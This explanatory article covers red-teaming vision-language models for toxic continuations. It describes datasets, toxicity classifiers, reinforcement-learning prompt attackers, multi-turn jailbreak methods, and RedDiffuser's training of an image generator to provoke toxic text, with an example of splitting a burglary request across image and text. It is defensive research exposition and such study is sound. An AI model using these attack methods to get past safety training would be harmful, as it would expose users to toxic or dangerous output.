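# Red-teaming vision-language models for toxic continuations with reinforcement learning

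## What toxic continuation is and how it is tested

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. For example, it can finish a sentence when a user supplies a picture and some opening words (the prefix). If the prefix is already insulting or threatening, the completion may be too. A toxic continuation is a completion that is offensive, threatening or hateful. Researchers look for toxic continuations by red-teaming, which means attacking a model with inputs they expect to make it fail, to find failures before they do harm. The model they attack is called the target model.

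### Obeying a request and continuing a sentence

Much red-teaming tests whether a model will obey a request it should refuse. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, built a dataset that includes many such requests. Its 5,200 image-question pairs cover accuracy, privacy, fairness and safety, and each is labelled to show whether the model should answer, answer with caution, or refuse. Some of the images show CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to block bots, and a model fails if it transcribes them. GPT-4V, itself a VLM, scores most of the responses out of ten, mainly on whether the tested model refused when it should have.

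A toxic continuation test measures whether a vision-language model (VLM) adds more harmful content when given harmful text and a harmless instruction to extend it. In *RedDiffuser*, Wang and Ma (2026) train an image generator to provoke such continuations. They argue that VLM safety tests have concentrated on explicit malicious instructions and so may overstate how safe the models are. Their test keeps the text prefix fixed and varies only the image.

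They present this as an audit of ordinary use, since unfinished hostile text will reach a deployed model through social media posts, user comments and long conversations. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work on the same task but call it a jailbreak, an attack that gets around a model's safety training. Hostile prefixes can turn up by accident, but "jailbreak" fits the pictures better, because the most effective ones in both studies come from a long optimization against a target model, which no ordinary user would run.

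### Where the prefixes come from

Both studies take their prefixes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that predates VLMs of this kind. Its sentences come from OpenWebText, a collection of about 8 million English documents linked from upvoted Reddit posts. Gehman and colleagues split the documents into sentences, dropped those shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest with Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score bands. They then split each sentence in half by word count. The first half became the prefix, which averaged 11.7 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the second half recorded how the human writer had continued.

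A sentence can be toxic even when its opening is not. About 22,000 of the prefixes score 0.5 or more for toxicity on their own, and about 77,000 score lower.

Gehman and colleagues gave the prefixes to five language models of the time and sampled 25 completions of each. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic completion for 87% of the toxic prefixes and for 50% of the non-toxic ones. Because one toxic completion in 25 is enough for a prefix to count, these figures are much higher than the share of single completions that are toxic. For 1,225 prefixes, all five models produced at least one completion with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prefixes were already toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to stop partway through a stock phrase with a crude ending.

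These hard cases became the "challenging" subset, marked by a true-or-false field in the released dataset, which has 99,442 entries in TensorFlow's catalog. Wang and Ma use 1,199 prompts from this subset, whereas Mao and colleagues sample 12,000 from the whole corpus, where more than three quarters of the prefixes are not toxic on their own. Toxicity figures from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

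*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to 17 languages. Its 425,000 prompts average about 400 tokens because most were made by cutting whole documents in half, rather than single sentences. Mao and colleagues use 1,000 of the English prompts to test whether an attack trained on RealToxicityPrompts also works on a different kind of text.

### Why refusal training may miss it

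A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then tune it on examples of good behavior. Many of the safety examples show a user asking for something harmful and the model declining, so on this account the model learns to react to harmful requests. A continuation prompt contains no harmful request. It returns the model to its original task of predicting the next words, where the best guess is that they will resemble the words so far.

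The pull of the earlier words is easy to measure. In *GLaM* (2021), a study of a large Google language model, the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts. Human writers show no such pattern in the same dataset: Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between the two halves of their sentences, because the offensive part usually sits in one half only. (Their sampling contributes to this. A sentence that they picked for its high score and that begins mildly has to turn nasty later.)

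Safety tuning somewhat reduces models' tendency to continue toxic prompts with toxic text, even though the tuning was not aimed at continuation. Jain and colleagues tested 62 text-only language models, all from before 2025. Untuned models had the highest average toxicity, 0.281 on the 0-to-1 scale, and models tuned to follow instructions or to match people's preferences had moderately lower averages. The correlation between the toxicity of prompt and continuation was 0.65 in untuned models, 0.44 after instruction tuning and 0.49 after preference tuning. For highly toxic prompts alone, the correlations in the two tuned groups fell to 0.18 and 0.16.

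Jain and colleagues also found that their web text elicited more toxicity from models than messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They suggest that preference tuning protects models better against what users type than against naturally occurring toxic text. This would explain the gap in refusal training, but it remains a hypothesis. Their prompts are long, and half of the source documents score as toxic by design, which would raise the measured toxicity under almost any theory.

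A developer who tests only with a safety detector could also approve a model that still completes insults. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective API with Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe content, and found that the two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.78). When they disagreed, Perspective API was better at catching open abuse and hate speech, while Llama Guard was better at catching subtler dangers.

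### How a picture changes the next word

Most VLMs consist of a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, typically one for each small patch of the image. A connecting module converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the picture and text as one sequence, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

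LLaVA, the main target model in both RedDiffuser and STARE, connects an image encoder, CLIP, to a language model. The connection varies between models. MiniGPT-4 uses a single linear layer, while InstructBLIP uses a larger module that takes the user's instruction into account. Fuyu, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, has no separate encoder and feeds image patches almost directly into the language model. In all of these models, the probabilities for the next word depend on both the image and the text.

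When a vision-language model is given the harmless prefix "The man at the door was holding" with a photograph of a courier, "a parcel" is a likely ending. Replacing the photograph with a drawing of a masked figure in the dark makes "a knife" more likely, even though the text is the same. An image can also shift probability toward a hostile ending when the prefix is hostile, and the person who chose the image doesn't have to write anything offensive.

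Mao and colleagues isolate the picture's effect by scoring the model's output with the picture and subtracting the score of its output from the text alone. If the output scores 0.6 with the picture and 0.2 without it, the picture's net effect is 0.4. Models choose their words partly at random, so one pair of outputs proves little, and the effect has to be averaged over many pairs. The subtraction also includes any effect of having an image at all, regardless of what it shows. Comparing an optimized picture with an ordinary generated one is a stricter test, and both studies include that comparison.

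### From scores to a toxicity rate

Researchers use classifiers to judge outputs because tens of thousands are too many to read by hand. Detoxify, free software that Laura Hanu built at Unitary, gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each of several labels. According to Hanu's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the "original" version has six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. It was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A comment in that dataset has a label if most of its annotators assigned it, according to TensorFlow's description. A second version, "unbiased", was trained on a different set of comments and adds a label for sexually explicit text.

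Perspective API does much the same job over the internet. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it for free since 2017. A program sends text with the names of the attributes it wants scored, and the service returns a score for each. In the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, one comment receives 0.9 out of 1.0 for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it may well make someone leave the discussion. The other attributes include severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

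Both classifiers score the text output alone, without the image, and both make errors, for instance when an output repeats a toxic prefix but adds nothing toxic.

To get from scores to a single result, researchers set a threshold. Gehman and colleagues treated a text as toxic from 0.5 upward, and Wang and Ma and Mao and colleagues both count scores above 0.5. The toxicity rate is the share of outputs that score above 0.5 on at least one label. Both papers report it in a column headed "Any", and Mao and colleagues also call it the attack success rate. Here are invented Detoxify scores for four outputs:

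| Output | Toxic | Severe toxic | Obscene | Threat | Insult | Identity hate | Above 0.5 on any label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.03 | Yes |
| B | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 | No |
| C | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Yes |
| D | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.03 | No |

Output A passes the threshold on two labels but counts only once. Output C counts because of its threat score alone. Two of the four outputs qualify, so the toxicity rate is 50%.

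The rate depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7, only A would qualify and the rate would be 25%; at 0.45, A, C and D would qualify and the rate would be 75%. The classifiers do not set the threshold. A reply on Detoxify's GitHub issue tracker suggests 0.7 as a starting point, depending on the use, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that researchers using Perspective API have chosen thresholds study by study, often without reporting how. The rate also does not reflect severity, since a score of 0.51 counts as much as 0.99. Finally, the rate depends on which labels are included. For Perspective API, Wang and Ma leave out insult and include sexually explicit content, so their "Any" figures from the two classifiers do not cover the same offenses.

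### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ in how much access they need. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, like a customer using a commercial model over the internet. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each pixel of a picture would change the probability of a given word. An attack that uses gradients to decide how to change the input is called a gradient-based attack.

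An attack that involves several models can combine white-box and black-box access. Mao and colleagues have white-box access to the image generator, which they retrain, but only black-box access to the target VLM. Wang and Ma have the same kinds of access. This setup is realistic because anyone can download and alter an open image generator, while the weights of most commercial VLMs are private. An attacker who lacks access even to a model's outputs can still try inputs that worked on another model. If those inputs also work on the new model, the attack transfers.

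### Image generators and reinforcement learning

The generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. A written description, the image prompt, guides this process. The broad content and layout tend to settle in the early steps and the fine detail in the late ones. Because the starting noise is random, one image prompt can yield many different pictures.

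Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, whereas ordinary training would require examples of the right answer, and nobody knows in advance which picture will bring out a toxic continuation. The learner has a policy, which is a probability distribution over its possible actions. After each attempt it receives a reward, a number for how well the attempt went. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more probable and actions that led to low rewards less probable. An action is the choice of the next word for an attacker that writes prompts, or one denoising step applied to the partly denoised picture for a diffusion model.

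In each round of training, the generator makes a picture, and the target model receives it with the prefix and writes a continuation. A classifier scores the continuation, and the score becomes the main part of the reward. The training algorithm calculates gradients only through the attacker's own generator. It needs only text from the target model, so the method works with black-box access.

The drawback is that the reward provides little information. Wang and Ma give it only after the last denoising step, so a single number covers the whole series and does not show which steps made the difference. A toxicity score also does not reward the attacker for varying its inputs. Once the attacker has found a few successful inputs, it may keep repeating them, a failure known as mode collapse. A red team that wanted a broad survey of a model's weaknesses then finds the same one repeatedly.

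## Reinforcement-learning attackers that write prompts

Researchers trained language models to write attack prompts before RedDiffuser and STARE trained image generators to make attack images. Both kinds of attacker are prone to mode collapse, and researchers have developed several remedies for it in text attackers.

### The training loop

An attacker that writes prompts learns in the same kind of loop as an image generator. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop: the attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers, a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is toxic, and a training algorithm updates the attacker using that estimate as the reward.

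The algorithm typically updates the policy by comparing each reward with an average of other rewards. If the average is 0.3, the algorithm raises the probability of each word choice that led to a prompt with a reward of 0.9, and lowers those probabilities for a prompt with a reward of 0.1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which many of these studies use, also limits how much one update can change the policy.

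Because the target model's answers vary, the attacker's real goal is a high average reward over many possible answers to a prompt.

### The penalty for drifting

With no other constraint, the attacker could drift into strings of characters that no user would type. Most studies therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the attacker from before reinforcement learning. The training algorithm then maximizes

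average reward − β × KL(attacker ‖ reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between the attacker's probability for a prompt and the reference model's, averaged over the prompts that the attacker writes. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every prompt, and it grows when the attacker concentrates on prompts that the reference model would rarely produce. The weight β sets how strongly the attacker is penalized for this divergence.

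The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. The attacker's probability for each prompt is proportional to

reference probability × exp(average reward / β)

A small β makes differences in reward count for a lot, and a large β keeps the attacker near the reference model.

### Mode collapse with two prompts

Suppose only two prompts exist, A with an average reward of 0.9 and B with 0.8. Both are good attacks that a developer would want to know about. The table gives the share of each prompt in the attacker's output under four rules, first with a reference model that assigns them equal probability, then with one that assigns B a much higher probability.

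| Rule | Reference: A 50%, B 50% | Reference: A 10%, B 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward alone | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 73 / 27 | 23 / 77 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 52 / 48 | 11 / 89 |
| Sample in proportion to reward | 53 / 47 | 53 / 47 |

Maximizing reward alone produces only A, because every use of B lowers the average. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, A is exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.7, times as likely as B, so A makes up 73% of the output and B 27%. With β = 1, the ratio is only about 1.1. With β = 0.01, A would make up more than 99.99% of the output, so a weak penalty hardly prevents collapse.

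The right-hand column shows a limit of the penalty, which pulls the attacker toward the reference model's typical outputs whether or not those outputs are varied. If the reference model almost never writes a certain kind of attack, a strong penalty keeps the attacker from writing it too.

Training can also collapse further than the objective requires. An attacker that uses A and B equally often has an average reward of 0.85. B's reward is below that average, so the update makes B less probable even though it still works very well. If the attacker stops writing B, it gets no more information about it. An attacker that never happened to try B would not discover it.

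### Early attackers and the reward for novelty

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used the loop against a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also served as the attacker. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, scored the replies.

Before any reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning with a light KL penalty raised the rate above 40%, but the attacker was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. The word "invisible" now appeared in 78% of its questions, typically because they asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

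Perez and colleagues added the KL penalty to prevent this. With the heaviest of the three penalties they tried, the attacker's questions were about as varied as those written by paid human adversaries, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. At most 19% of the attacker's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the human ones. An offensive reply is arguably a worse failure when the question was polite.

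In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) added a bonus for unpredictable output and two novelty rewards to an objective that also includes the toxicity score and the KL penalty. One novelty reward falls when a prompt shares short word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other falls when it is close to them in meaning. Both compare the prompt with everything the attacker has written during training, so the reward for a successful prompt falls as the attacker repeats it. In the two-prompt example, a novelty reward of 0.2 for the unused prompt B would raise its total to 1.0, above A's 0.9.

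Hong and colleagues' first experiment resembles the toxic continuation test but uses only text. The attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, received the opening of a movie review and added a few words. A second GPT-2 model continued the text, and a hate-speech classifier scored the continuation. The curious attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker, with much more varied prompts. Against target models tuned to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic answers than the other methods. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps in that setting because successful prompts are harder to find.

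They also tested simpler ways to vary the prompts. Raising the KL weight made the prompts more diverse but less effective, and no weight they tried matched the curious attacker on both counts. Choosing words more randomly helped, though less than the novelty rewards did. Another method rewarded the attacker when the target model's answers varied, but this did little to diversify the prompts, because an attacker can get varied answers by reusing prompts.

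The paper's most prominent result is that its attacker found 196 prompts to which LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training, gave answers that the classifier flagged as toxic. This result deserves some doubt because several of the published examples look harmless. In one, the model tells the user that a career in medicine is not feasible because the user is a language model. The classifier gave this confused but polite reply a toxicity probability of 94%. An attacker that learns from a classifier's score will also learn to trigger the classifier's mistakes, and a novelty reward encourages it to find many different ones.

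### Sampling attacks instead of maximizing reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a model trained to match its output probabilities to a target distribution. A GFlowNet attacker should generate each prompt with probability in proportion to its reward, instead of searching for a single best prompt. Seanie Lee and colleagues were the first to apply GFlowNets to red-teaming, in 2024.

Their training rule gives each prompt a weight. The attacker should generate each prompt with a probability equal to its weight divided by Z, the sum of the weights of all possible prompts. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the attacker's actual probability and this target probability. It also estimates Z, because there are too many possible prompts to compute the sum directly.

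Yun and colleagues weight each prompt as Lee and colleagues did, by the reference probability times exp(average reward / β). These weights define exactly the best policy under the KL penalty, so in the two-prompt example with β = 0.1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet attacker would also arrive at 73% and 27%. The GFlowNet's advantage is that its training rule applies to any prompt, no matter when the attacker wrote it, so it can keep learning from stored successes. PPO learns from the attacker's recent output, so if a kind of attack disappears from that output, it disappears from training too.

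GFlowNet attackers still collapse in practice. Yun and colleagues show example prompts from one that all ask how to find out where somebody lives. They also found that the average distance in meaning between prompts, a common measure of diversity, can be high even when most prompts belong to a few categories of harm, so they added a measure based on the categories.

#### Changing the target model during the attack

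*Active Attacks* aims to make attack prompts more diverse by updating the target model during the attack. At regular intervals, Yun and colleagues train the target model to refuse the prompts that have worked so far, then reset the attacker to its original state and start again. Once the target model refuses a prompt, the reward for that prompt falls toward zero, and a different prompt becomes the best available. The attacker finds the easy attacks first and the harder ones in later rounds. In their experiments, diversity stopped growing after about five rounds.

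Active Attacks compares its attacker with others by how useful their prompts are for defense. For each attacker, the paper trains a copy of the target model to refuse 1,024 of the attacker's prompts, then measures how often this copy withstands prompts from a range of attackers. Averaged over four small target models, the defense rate was 99.7% after training on prompts from Active Attacks, 91.0% with a plain GFlowNet attacker and 82.9% with PPO plus a novelty reward. Training on prompts collected against a model with 1.5 billion parameters also protected nine larger models, each with a defense rate above 97%.

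The abstract reports an improvement in attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, "a relative gain greater than 400x", but the two figures come from attacks on different models, so they don't show that one attacker became 400 times as successful on the same test. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on prompts from Active Attacks. The gap is good evidence that Active Attacks covers most of what the plain GFlowNet attacker finds and much more.

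The repairs added only about 6% to the training time, but they require the target model's weights, so the method suits developers testing their own models. An outsider with black-box access could run it only on a substitute model.

#### Sampling in proportion to reward

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) remove the reference probabilities from the weights, so that the attacker samples prompts in proportion to the reward alone, as in the last row of the two-prompt table. They also avoid estimating Z, which they say makes training unstable, by comparing prompts in pairs. Z cancels out of the ratio between two prompts' probabilities, and that ratio should match the ratio of their rewards. If A's reward is 1.125 times B's but the attacker writes A nine times as often, the update lowers the probability ratio toward 1.125. They skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the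 difference may be noise.

An attacker that samples in proportion to reward can produce mostly nonsense, because toxicity classifiers often give meaningless text a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there is far more meaningless text than good attacks. If one real attack scored 0.9 and a thousand nonsense strings scored 0.2 each, the real attack would make up less than half a percent of the attacker's output. In the experiments, attackers trained on the toxicity score alone produced no successful attacks.

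Kwon and colleagues solve this with a fluency test. A reference model calculates how probable each word of the prompt is, and the test averages the probabilities of only the least probable words. If that average is too low, the prompt gets no reward. Any prompt that passes keeps its full reward, however unusual its subject. With ordinary GFlowNet training, replacing the reference probabilities with the fluency test raised the number of distinct successful attacks from 14 to 67. Comparing prompts in pairs raised it to 108, and skipping the noisy pairs raised it to 121.

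The main experiment drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by meaning. The target model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the figures are averages of three runs:

| Attacker | Prompts that succeeded | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
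| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO is the clearest case of mode collapse. More than 90% of its prompts worked, but they amounted to only three distinct attacks. A developer who looked only at the success rate would rate PPO about as highly as Stable-GFlowNet.

Some of the other rows are harder to interpret. Rainbow Teaming prompts a language model without training it and sorts the results by style and topic. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker trained with reinforcement learning on other target models, and Kwon and colleagues used it as released. The curiosity result is much worse than Hong and colleagues' work would suggest, but it comes from a rival team's version of the method on a different target model. The number of distinct attacks also depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as one. Active Attacks is missing from this comparison, so the figures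 don't show which of the two newer methods finds more attacks.

On four models that the attacker had not trained against, Stable-GFlowNet found between 35 and 90 distinct attacks, more than any other method tested.

### Attacking over a whole conversation

The attackers described so far send one prompt and receive one answer. Attackers that hold a conversation must choose among many more possible sequences of messages, and may receive a reward only at the end. The two studies below test whether a model will fulfil a harmful request rather than whether it produces toxic continuations, but their training methods are relevant because an image generator also takes many steps before it receives a reward.

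Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, split the attacker into two policies. The upper policy reads the conversation and chooses a strategy for the next message, and the lower policy writes the message word by word. The main reward is the harmfulness of the target model's answer minus the harmfulness of the attacker's message, so it is highest when a mild message draws a very harmful answer. To give each word its own reward instead of an equal share of the message's reward, they remove words from the finished message and measure how much the score changes.

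Within five turns, the full system succeeded on 75.2% of the test requests against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 31.2% for the lower policy alone. In both cases, the target model saw only the latest message. When it could see the whole conversation, as a deployed chatbot would, the full system's success rate fell to 62.5%.

Choosing a strategy first also made the attacks more varied, although the reward did not include variety. In a longer test of up to 30 turns, the average distance in meaning between attacks was 0.92 for the full system and 0.55 for the lower policy alone. Random changes to single words often leave a message's meaning intact, but a new strategy changes the whole message.

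*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL-penalized objective to complete conversations. At each turn the attacker writes several messages, each of which starts a new branch of the conversation. The system drops branches that are malformed or off topic. A finished conversation receives a reward of 1 if any answer in it was harmful and 0 otherwise. The update compares conversations within a group.

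Branching increased diversity, but less with eight messages per turn than with four. Guo and colleagues measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which is lower when texts share fewer word sequences. The score fell from 0.55 with one message per turn to 0.16 with four, then rose to 0.27 with eight, as similar messages began to appear.

The attacker trained against a single model with one billion parameters and was then tested on twelve others. It succeeded on 81.5% of the requests on average, 44.2 percentage points more than the best earlier method. GPT-4o judged success in this test, while a different classifier had supplied the rewards during training, so it is less likely that the attacker had merely learned the weak points of one classifier. Agreement between GPT-4o and human raters was substantial, though the check covered only 30 conversations.

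A classifier also limits which failures an attacker can find. If the reward comes from a content-safety model, the attacker may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other harms. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a written description of the failure to look for, such as generating malware. One language model turns the description into a list of criteria, and another uses the criteria to judge the target model's answers. The trained attacker also did better than the untrained model on goals held out of training, with success measured by separate detectors. The approach could help where no good classifier exists, but the reward is only as reliable as the model that judges the answers.

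### From text to image-text pairs

An attacker can change the text given to a VLM, the image, or both. In 2024, Liu, Cai and colleagues presented Arondight, an early red-teaming system for VLMs that automatically generated multimodal jailbreak prompts.

In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu (2025) use reinforcement learning to produce pairs in which the picture and the text are each harmless but together express a harmful request. For example, a request for help with a burglary might become a photograph of a locked door and a question about how to open "this" quietly. Such pairs are rare in existing data. The main test set for them, SIUO, has only 167 examples, all made by hand.

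Their system, ImpForge, begins with harmful text requests from an existing dataset. It picks out a word that a photograph can show and finds a harmless picture to match. A language model then rewrites the request, and PPO trains it with three rewards:

- The safety reward is high when a guard model considers the new text safe on its own.
- The semantic reward is high when the picture and the new text together stay close in meaning to the original request.
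- The overlap reward is high when the text does not repeat what the picture shows, which favors "this" over "door".

A KL penalty keeps the rewriting model near its starting point. The training loop has no target model, so all three rewards depend only on the original request, the picture and the new text. Zhang and colleagues left out the target model so that the pairs would work against many different models, but this means training never checks whether a pair causes a failure.

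They tested the rewriting afterward on models from 2024 and early 2025. Rewriting the requests while keeping the same pictures raised the success rate from 9.8% to 70.4% against GPT-4o and from 9.0% to 44.4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures probably overstate the harm, because for both models any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. If the rewriting had removed a request's harmful meaning, an ordinary helpful answer would also have counted.

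The ImpForge pairs were more valuable as training data for a defense. Zhang and colleagues used them to train CrossGuard, a guard model that screens pictures and text before they reach a VLM. They built it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its 1,616 training examples also included more obvious attacks and harmless questions about pictures.

CrossGuard did well on three sets of attacks it was not trained on. It let through 0.72% of the attacks in JailBreakV, 0.38% in MM-SafetyBench and 5.39% (9 of 167) in SIUO. Trained without the ImpForge pairs, the guard let through 60.33% of SIUO. This is the best evidence that the guard learned something general from the generated pairs, since people wrote the SIUO examples independently. Zhang and colleagues also report that CrossGuard let harmless questions through at a high rate, so it did not get these results by blocking everything.

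CrossGuard learned to recognize harmful requests, and none of these tests measures toxic continuation. ImpForge also keeps the image fixed during training, because optimizing images takes much more computation than rewriting text. RedDiffuser trains the image generator instead, despite the extra computation.

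## Training an image generator to provoke toxic text

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Red Team Diffuser*, first described RedDiffuser's method, and Wang and Ma's 2026 paper is the final version.

A language model first searches for a suitable image prompt for each prefix. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the image generator so that the images it makes from those prompts provoke more toxic continuations.

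Some earlier black-box attacks used only the first of these ideas. In IDEATOR, for example, one VLM writes image prompts to attack another, and an ordinary image generator produces the images. Wang and colleagues argue that using an ordinary generator limits such attacks, because its developers trained it to depict descriptions faithfully. A faithful image is not necessarily the one that makes another model's text most toxic.

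### Searching for image prompts

The search gives a prefix to Gemini Pro, a Google language model, which writes an image prompt that keeps the prefix's subject and hints at further harm. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, produces an image from that prompt. The target model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, receives the image with the prefix and continues the text. Detoxify then scores the continuation for toxicity.

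Gemini then writes another image prompt for the same prefix. If the new prompt scores higher than the previous one, the search continues. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the previous prompt. For example, if four image prompts in a row score 0.35, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58, the search stops at the fourth and keeps the third, even if a fifth would have scored higher.

This is a greedy search, meaning that it takes each improvement as it comes and never accepts a step down. It is also likely to be short. In the published pseudocode, Gemini receives only the prefix in each round, so a new image prompt does not build on the score of the last one. If the scores were independent random draws, the search would try about 2.7 image prompts on average. (The chance that the first n scores come in rising order is 1/n!, and adding up these chances from n = 0 gives the number e.)

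Each score also comes from only one picture and one continuation, so an image prompt can score high by chance. Averaging over several pictures would rank the image prompts more reliably but would require more queries to the target model.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

The search leaves the generator unchanged. Wang and colleagues train the generator with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which Black, Janner and colleagues introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

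Black and colleagues wanted to train image generators toward goals that a prompt cannot express. One goal they tested was a small file size after compression. People rarely mention file size in captions, so a generator has little chance to learn what a request for a small file means. The toxicity of another model's text is a similar goal because a program can measure it, but people don't mention it in captions.

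To adjust a policy, the training algorithm has to calculate the probability of each action. This is impractical for a whole picture, because countless paths lead from random noise to the same picture. The calculation is much easier for a single denoising step. The network predicts the step's average result and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of known variance, so the possible results follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centered on the prediction.

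DDPO treats each step as a decision. The steps count down from pure noise, x_T, to the finished picture, x_0:

- The state consists of the image prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy picture x_t.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture x_{t−1}.
- The policy is p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), the probability that a generator with weights θ produces this cleaner picture.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the finished picture earns r(x_0, c).

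In Black and colleagues' experiments, a picture took 50 steps, so the generator made 50 decisions for each reward.

DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on all three test goals: small files, large files and a predicted rating of beauty. Reward-weighted regression treats the whole picture as one decision. It generates pictures, gives more weight to those with high rewards, and repeats ordinary training on them. DDPO probably did better because it uses the exact probability of each step, whereas reward-weighted regression uses an approximate probability for the finished picture.

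### From a score to a change in the weights

Training tries to raise the average reward, J. Ignoring the separate steps for a moment, J is the sum over all possible pictures x of each picture's probability times its reward:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(x) r(x)

A change in the generator's weights changes how probable each picture is. It does not change the reward that a given picture would earn. The gradient of J, written ∇J, therefore involves only the gradient of the probabilities:

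∇J = Σ r(x) ∇p_θ(x)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. A rule for logarithms, ∇log p = ∇p / p, turns it into an average over the generator's own pictures:

∇J = Σ p_θ(x) r(x) ∇log p_θ(x) = average of r(x) ∇log p_θ(x)

The attacker can now estimate the gradient by generating pictures, scoring them and taking the average. For continuous quantities such as pixel values, the sums become integrals, but the argument is the same. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives this estimator and lists its other names, including REINFORCE.

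To apply the formula to a diffusion model, DDPO uses the probability of a whole path from noise to picture. This is the product of the probabilities of the steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

∇J = average of r(x_0, c) × Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

The starting noise does not depend on the weights, so it drops out.

This formula contains derivatives of the generator only, and the reward is just a number that multiplies them, so black-box access to the target model is enough.

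Other estimators differentiate the reward itself, so they need a reward that changes smoothly with the picture. Generated text does not change smoothly, since a model writes either one word or another. An estimator that uses only the reward's value avoids this problem, but its estimates tend to be noisy. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* compares three estimators on a simple quadratic function, and this one generally varies the most, although the ranking changes with the function. An attacker therefore needs many pictures for a reliable update.

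#### An example in one dimension

Suppose that a "picture" is a single number, which the generator draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that training can change only the mean. The gradient of log p with respect to the mean is the drawn number minus the mean, divided by the variance. Since the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, this gradient equals the drawn number.

The generator draws +1 and −1, and the resulting continuations earn rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting a baseline of 0.4, the average of the two rewards, gives these contributions:

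- For the sample +1: (0.6 − 0.4) × (+1) = 0.2
- For the sample −1: (0.2 − 0.4) × (−1) = 0.2

The estimated gradient is their average, 0.2. It is positive, so the update moves the mean toward +1, the sample with the higher reward. With a step size of 0.5, the mean would move from 0 to 0.1.

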